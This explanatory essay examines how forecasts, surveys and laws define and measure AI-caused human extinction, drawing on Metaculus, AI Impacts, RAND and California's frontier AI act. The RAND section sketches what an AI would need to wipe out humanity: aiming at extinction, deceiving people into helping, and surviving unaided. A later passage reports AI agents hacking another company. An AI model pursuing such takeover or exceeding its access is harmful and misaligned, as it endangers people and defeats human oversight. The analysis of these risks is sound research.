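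The superforecasters' 9% and the experts' 6% are estimates for different outcomes. The superforecasters were less worried than the experts about both outcomes, but a reader who saw only these two figures might think they were more worried.

Experts and superforecasters first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and then joined mixed teams. In the last stage they looked at another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts at each stage, and the organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months neither group had persuaded the other much. The researchers suggest that people may look mainly for evidence that supports their own view when no one is likely to prove them wrong.

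Since both groups answered the same questions, differences in what they meant by "extinction" cannot explain much of the gap.

### Who counts as human on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts. One of its best-known questions is *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, which the user jzima opened in 2017. By October 2025 about 1,800 people had answered it, and their combined estimate was a 1% chance.

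The question requires that no humans be left. Under its resolution criterion (the written rule for deciding the answer), a biological creature counts as human if an unbroken chain of live births connects it to people who lived around the year 2000, or if it could have viable offspring with such people. The rule explicitly excludes AIs, uploads, and engineered beings of another species who grew in artificial wombs.

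A child with edited genes therefore counts as human if a human mother gives birth to her, however extensive the edits. Vonnegut's furry swimmers would also count, for the same reason. This test is close to the lineage definition of a species, while the alternative test resembles Mayr's definition, which is based on interbreeding.

The alternative is needed for cases like the plague after which machines raise children from frozen embryos. These children had no birth mother, but most of them could have had children with people from 2000. An infertile girl among them would fail both tests, although nearly everyone would call her human. This would matter only if she were the last person alive, and a sensible judge would probably overlook the wording, but the definition could have included her with a few more words.

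Other questions treat successors differently. A question on a play-money prediction market, *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe was the correct level of AI risk for us to assess in 2023?*, covers extinction or a worse fate due to AI before 2075. Its definition of humanity includes any non-biological successors that people voluntarily became. If everyone freely chose to upload their minds, that would count as survival under this definition but as extinction under Metaculus's.

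The Metaculus question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?*, which the user lbiii opened in 2024, also uses the tournament's threshold. It stood at 2% with 76 forecasters, which is higher than the site's forecast for human extinction from all causes. Both figures could be right, because a population can fall below 5,000 without reaching zero, but then someone would have to be alive in 2100 in at least half of the cases where AI causes such a fall. It is more likely that the two questions attracted different people, and the site's rounding to whole percentages may also exaggerate the gap.

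A deadline can add another term that needs defining. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, which the user will_aldred opened in 2024, had an estimate of 2% from 142 forecasters. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Two people who agree about every danger may give different answers because one of them counts a weaker system as AGI, and so starts the five years well before the arrival of the system that might kill us.

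### Scoring a question when nobody is left

Forecasting sites reward people for being right, but nobody will collect a reward for correctly predicting human extinction. A commenter quoted in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* half-jokingly recommended giving extinction the lowest possible probability, because that forecast earns the most points if humanity survives and nobody will care about the score if it doesn't.

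The arithmetic supports the joke. The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, penalises a forecaster by the square of the distance between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a woman believes that the risk of extinction is 5% and announces a probability *p*. If someone were sure to score her forecast, her expected penalty would be

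0.05 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.95 × *p*²

Her expected penalty is lowest when *p* is 5%, so she does best by reporting her true estimate. But if everyone were dead, nobody could apply the penalty in the first term, so she expects to lose only 0.95 × *p*², which is lowest when *p* is zero.

A forecaster would lose very little by being honest, since a forecast of 5% has an expected penalty of about 0.002, and many people will give their true opinion anyway. The problem is more serious in a market that uses real money. A contract that pays a dollar when humans go extinct is worth nothing to anyone, however likely extinction is, so its price doesn't measure the risk. The one exception is a question that counts only biological humans, because if everyone had uploaded, the uploads could collect their winnings.

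Forecasting tournaments usually improve people's judgement by showing them how accurate they were. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that this works badly for existential risk because feedback is slow and good short-term indicators of the long-term outcome are hard to find. The researchers who ran the persuasion tournament tried several workarounds, each with a weakness.

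The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included questions that people could check within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 of them by mid-2025 and found that experts and superforecasters had done equally well overall. That result gives us no reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction risk. Even if one group had clearly done better, it might only have been better at short-term questions.

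For the distant questions, participants were asked to predict what other participants would say. These predictions can be scored immediately, and the scoring rewards people for thinking about the strongest arguments on the other side. But if everyone shares a mistake, they can all score well by predicting each other's wrong answers.

Answers of this kind are also easy to misreport. In a later survey, the institute asked its panel what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had best matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as the probability of that scenario. But someone could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* includes a reader's account of the correction.

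Writing a question about permanent catastrophes that people survive is harder still. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. They forecast whether an "existential catastrophe" would happen by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million, or the world economy stayed below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years. A member of the team says in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies* that they struggled to find satisfactory criteria for an unrecoverable dystopia, and especially for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

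Defining "permanent" as lasting a million years is exact, but a forecast that uses this definition can't be settled within anyone's lifetime. The wording also leaves out a permanent tyranny in a rich society. Someone writing a question about collapse could instead list the skills, materials and population needed to rebuild, and ask whether people will still have them on a given date. Forecasters would argue about whether the list was right, but someone could check whether people had what was on it.

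The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was about 0.1%, while the concerned group's was about 20%. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years, and included severe falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction, the sceptics' median was about 30% and the concerned group's was about 40%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would do serious harm and how bad the harm would be, which a single question about extinction this century would not have revealed.

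### One survey question about two outcomes

The most widely quoted figures on AI and extinction come from surveys by AI Impacts, a research organisation. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Different respondents saw different versions of the question.

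| What the respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause such an outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

If people fail to control an advanced AI and it kills everyone, AI advances have caused human extinction, so the outcome in the third row cannot be more likely than the outcome in the first. Yet the people asked about the third-row outcome gave higher answers. No individual contradicted themselves, because different people answered each version. A likely explanation is that mentioning loss of control brought a vivid story to mind, whereas the general wording left people to think of one for themselves. The 2022 survey produced the same two medians.

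All the respondents also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst effect was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. Extinction is given here as an example of an extremely bad effect, so a respondent who thought a painless extinction would be neutral could put it under a different heading.

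AI Impacts conducted its next survey of researchers in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer to the general version of the question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median had doubled in about a year, but the mean had risen by only about two percentage points. Many people answer such questions with round numbers such as 5% or 10%. When the middle respondent is near the border between those two groups, a few different answers can move the median from 5% to 10%. The survey is good evidence that many AI researchers take the danger seriously, but weaker evidence that they have become twice as worried. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, and according to Portfolio, the survey's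 authors think it probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less.

The same survey shows how much a definition can matter in forecasts about automation. Respondents' answers implied a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation only by 2098. Occupations seem to be made up of tasks, so the dates should be close together. The researchers do not know why they are 56 years apart.

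Answers to the joined question don't show how likely researchers think extinction is. Suppose Elif gives a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone and no chance that it will disempower people who survive. Farid thinks it will never kill everyone but has a 10% chance of taking permanent control. Both would answer 10%, so the survey would record that they agree. But Elif might want to spend money on refuges and defences against engineered diseases, while Farid might want laws to keep important decisions under human control.

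It also doesn't show what respondents thought was "similarly" severe. A researcher who thinks nothing is as bad as extinction may leave out every future with survivors, while another may include a world where everyone is rich and comfortable but AI makes all the important decisions. The question doesn't mention successors, so we cannot tell whether respondents counted peaceful replacement by flourishing machines.

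A survey could fix much of this problem by asking separately for the chance that no *Homo sapiens* will be alive on a certain date and the chance that humans will be alive then but permanently unable to control their future. Readers could add the two answers to get the combined figure.

Other researchers have reused the joined wording, partly so they can compare results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted it for the audience at an event at Harvard. The median answer before the event fell between 40% and 60%, many times the 5% from the 2023 survey. But people who attend such an event are unusual, and they chose from ranges instead of writing a number. The adapted question also included the word "unimpeded" in a parenthesis, which may have led people to ignore efforts to reduce the danger and so give higher figures.

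*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the question. The term "existential risk" in the title fits the joined wording better than "extinction" would. The models' 10% is not independent support for the researchers' 10%, because the models learned from human writing, which includes many discussions of this subject and probably reports of the earlier surveys.

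### How a forecast loses its deadline or its condition

In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger wrote that the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade was greater than 10%. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports this correctly in its body, but the summary at the top says "this decade". Hubinger's decade ends in 2036, while most people would take "this decade" to end around 2030, so the summary gives extinction the same probability in less than half the time.

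The headline is also about a 10% chance that AI "could" kill us all, whereas a forecast of extinction gives the chance that it will. Someone might think AI is 90% likely to be able to kill everyone by 2036 but only 1% likely to do so. Most readers probably understand what the headline means, but a survey question should avoid "could".

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects two more estimates from people who have worked at leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving put the risk of extinction at about 50%, but gave no time frame in the statement cited. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's figure is conditional, so his overall estimate may be lower. If he thought there was an even chance of effective regulation, and that regulation would remove the danger, his overall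 estimate for the three years would be 35%. We still could not compare that with Irving's estimate without knowing what period Irving's covers.

Some claims do state the outcome clearly. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that he meant everyone on the planet dying, down to "the last human drawing the last breath". In the same report, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that evidence could prove them wrong.

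Soares's definition meets that demand if he adds a date, because anyone alive on that date would prove him wrong. Khlaaf still has a point, since waiting to find out is useless as a safety policy. Forecasters can help by also predicting earlier steps that we could observe, such as an AI running a biology laboratory without human help. If such a prediction failed, it would count against their account, but it would not prove that AI was safe.

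Some forecasters estimate the chance of measurable harm instead of extinction. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes a report in which more than 270 experts gave a 10% chance that, without more safeguards, AI would cause catastrophic harm within five years, defined as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses. The deadline and the condition are clear, but the definition covers very different events. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people. A purely financial disaster of that size would meet the definition even if nobody died, and the 10% figure does not show how much of the risk is purely financial.

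### What RAND had to show

Forecasters can give a probability of extinction without saying how it would happen. In 2025, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, instead asked whether they could describe a way for AI to kill every human being. Their report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, treats catastrophes that leave survivors as a separate matter.

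Michael Vermeer, who co-wrote the report, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team began with the hypothesis that no scenario they could describe would make AI conclusively an extinction threat, because humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to refute this by examining nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate.

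A disease that killed 99.99% of people would far exceed the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, but about 800,000 people would survive. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, it would have to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity. To meet RAND's definition, it would also have to kill those last few thousand.

The researchers concluded that a nuclear war would probably not cause human extinction, even if AI set off every warhead in the world. A combination of engineered diseases might kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would also have to deal with communities that cut themselves off. The researchers found the climate scenario harder to dismiss. Some industrial gases warm the planet thousands of times more strongly than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes might make the whole Earth uninhabitable for people, though an AI would have to produce them without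 anyone stopping it.

The definition requires the AI in each scenario to aim at extinction, control important physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping, and keep itself running after people were extinct. An AI that aimed only to seize power could stop once nobody could resist, and it might need people to maintain its power stations. A report on permanent disempowerment would have listed fewer requirements and might have reached a more worrying conclusion.

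RAND could not show that AI could cause extinction, but it could not rule this out either. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reported that the study had found AI currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. "Unlikely" suggests a low probability, but the researchers had asked whether extinction was possible and what it would take. Failing to find a conclusive route to extinction is some evidence that extinction would be difficult. It is weaker evidence about methods that nobody has thought of, which is why Kaplan and Garrick wanted every list of risks to include an "other" category.

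### Why laws count deaths and dollars

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, a US federal law, defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Pielke quotes this in *Global Existential Risks*, along with the definition of global catastrophic risk, which covers events serious enough to significantly harm or set back human civilisation on a global scale.

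Congress therefore uses "existential risk" more narrowly than Bostrom or Ord do. Under the Act, an everlasting world dictatorship could count as a global catastrophic risk but not an existential one. The Act doesn't define "human" or specify whether successors count.

It also doesn't specify how much harm is "significant". The COVID-19 pandemic killed millions of people and closed schools across the world, and readers could reasonably disagree about whether it set civilisation back. This vagueness does little damage because the Act calls for a study, and nobody is punished if the study includes too many dangers. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 117-254* describes the bill as creating a committee to determine the full range of such risks and how likely each one is.

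The Act also avoids two common faults by requiring separate estimates of likelihood and consequences, and by specifying the next 30 years as the period they cover. The resulting assessment, by Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) at RAND, covers asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, pandemics, severe climate change and AI. It keeps the Act's distinction between setting civilisation back and ending the species.

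A law that tells companies what to do needs a firmer definition. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) applies to developers of the most powerful AI models, and requires the largest of them to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

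In 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments made it closely resemble California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

These numbers are much smaller than those in the forecasts. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, or 16 million times California's threshold of 50. Lawmakers have good reasons to set the threshold so low. Courts already count deaths and put a price on damage in ordinary lawsuits, but they have no established way to measure lost potential, and no prosecutor could bring a case after human extinction. A company can also plan for a disaster that kills 50 people, and a legislator can vote to prevent one without believing that AI might end the world.

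An earlier Californian bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, referred to "mass casualties" without giving a number, so a company would have had to guess whether 20 deaths qualified.

The low threshold puts a disaster that kills 51 people in the same class as one that kills everybody, so it gives a company no reason to work harder to prevent the second. A developer might prevent a hundred small accidents and overlook a danger that comes without minor warning signs. Requiring a single incident also excludes the slow damage that Kasirzadeh describes. People could become permanently disempowered without a catastrophe in the legal sense if nobody died or lost property along the way.

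The Los Angeles Times reports that about 700 of OpenAI's agents hacked into another AI company this summer. That looks like the sort of conduct that worries Californian lawmakers, but nobody died, so the attack itself would meet the Act's threshold only if it had caused more than $1 billion in damage. A measure of whether AI is becoming harder to control should also count such incidents, even when they cause little damage.

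### A checklist

- Say who counts as human, and try the rule on a few strange cases. Metaculus's wording excludes an infertile girl from an artificial womb, and two forecasting sites would disagree about whether humanity had survived if everyone freely uploaded.
- Give a number and a period for any harm short of extinction. The federal Act leaves "significantly harm" open, and the tournament's five-year window would miss universal infertility for decades.
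- Ask about each outcome separately. The AI Impacts question cannot distinguish Elif's fears from Farid's, and "a million deaths or $100 billion" includes disasters that kill nobody.
- Write the deadline as a date. "The next decade" became "this decade" within one newspaper article.
- State what people are assumed to do about the danger. Williams's 70% supposed that there would be no regulation or slowdown, and the Harvard question contained the word "unimpeded".
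- Decide who will check the answer, and when. Nobody can score a forecast after extinction or wait a million years to confirm a collapse.
- Report the result in the words of the question. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct a prediction about its panel's opinions that it had presented as a prediction about AI.
- Choose the threshold for the job. Fifty deaths suits a law that companies must obey, but it would tell a forecaster almost nothing about whether the human race will survive.
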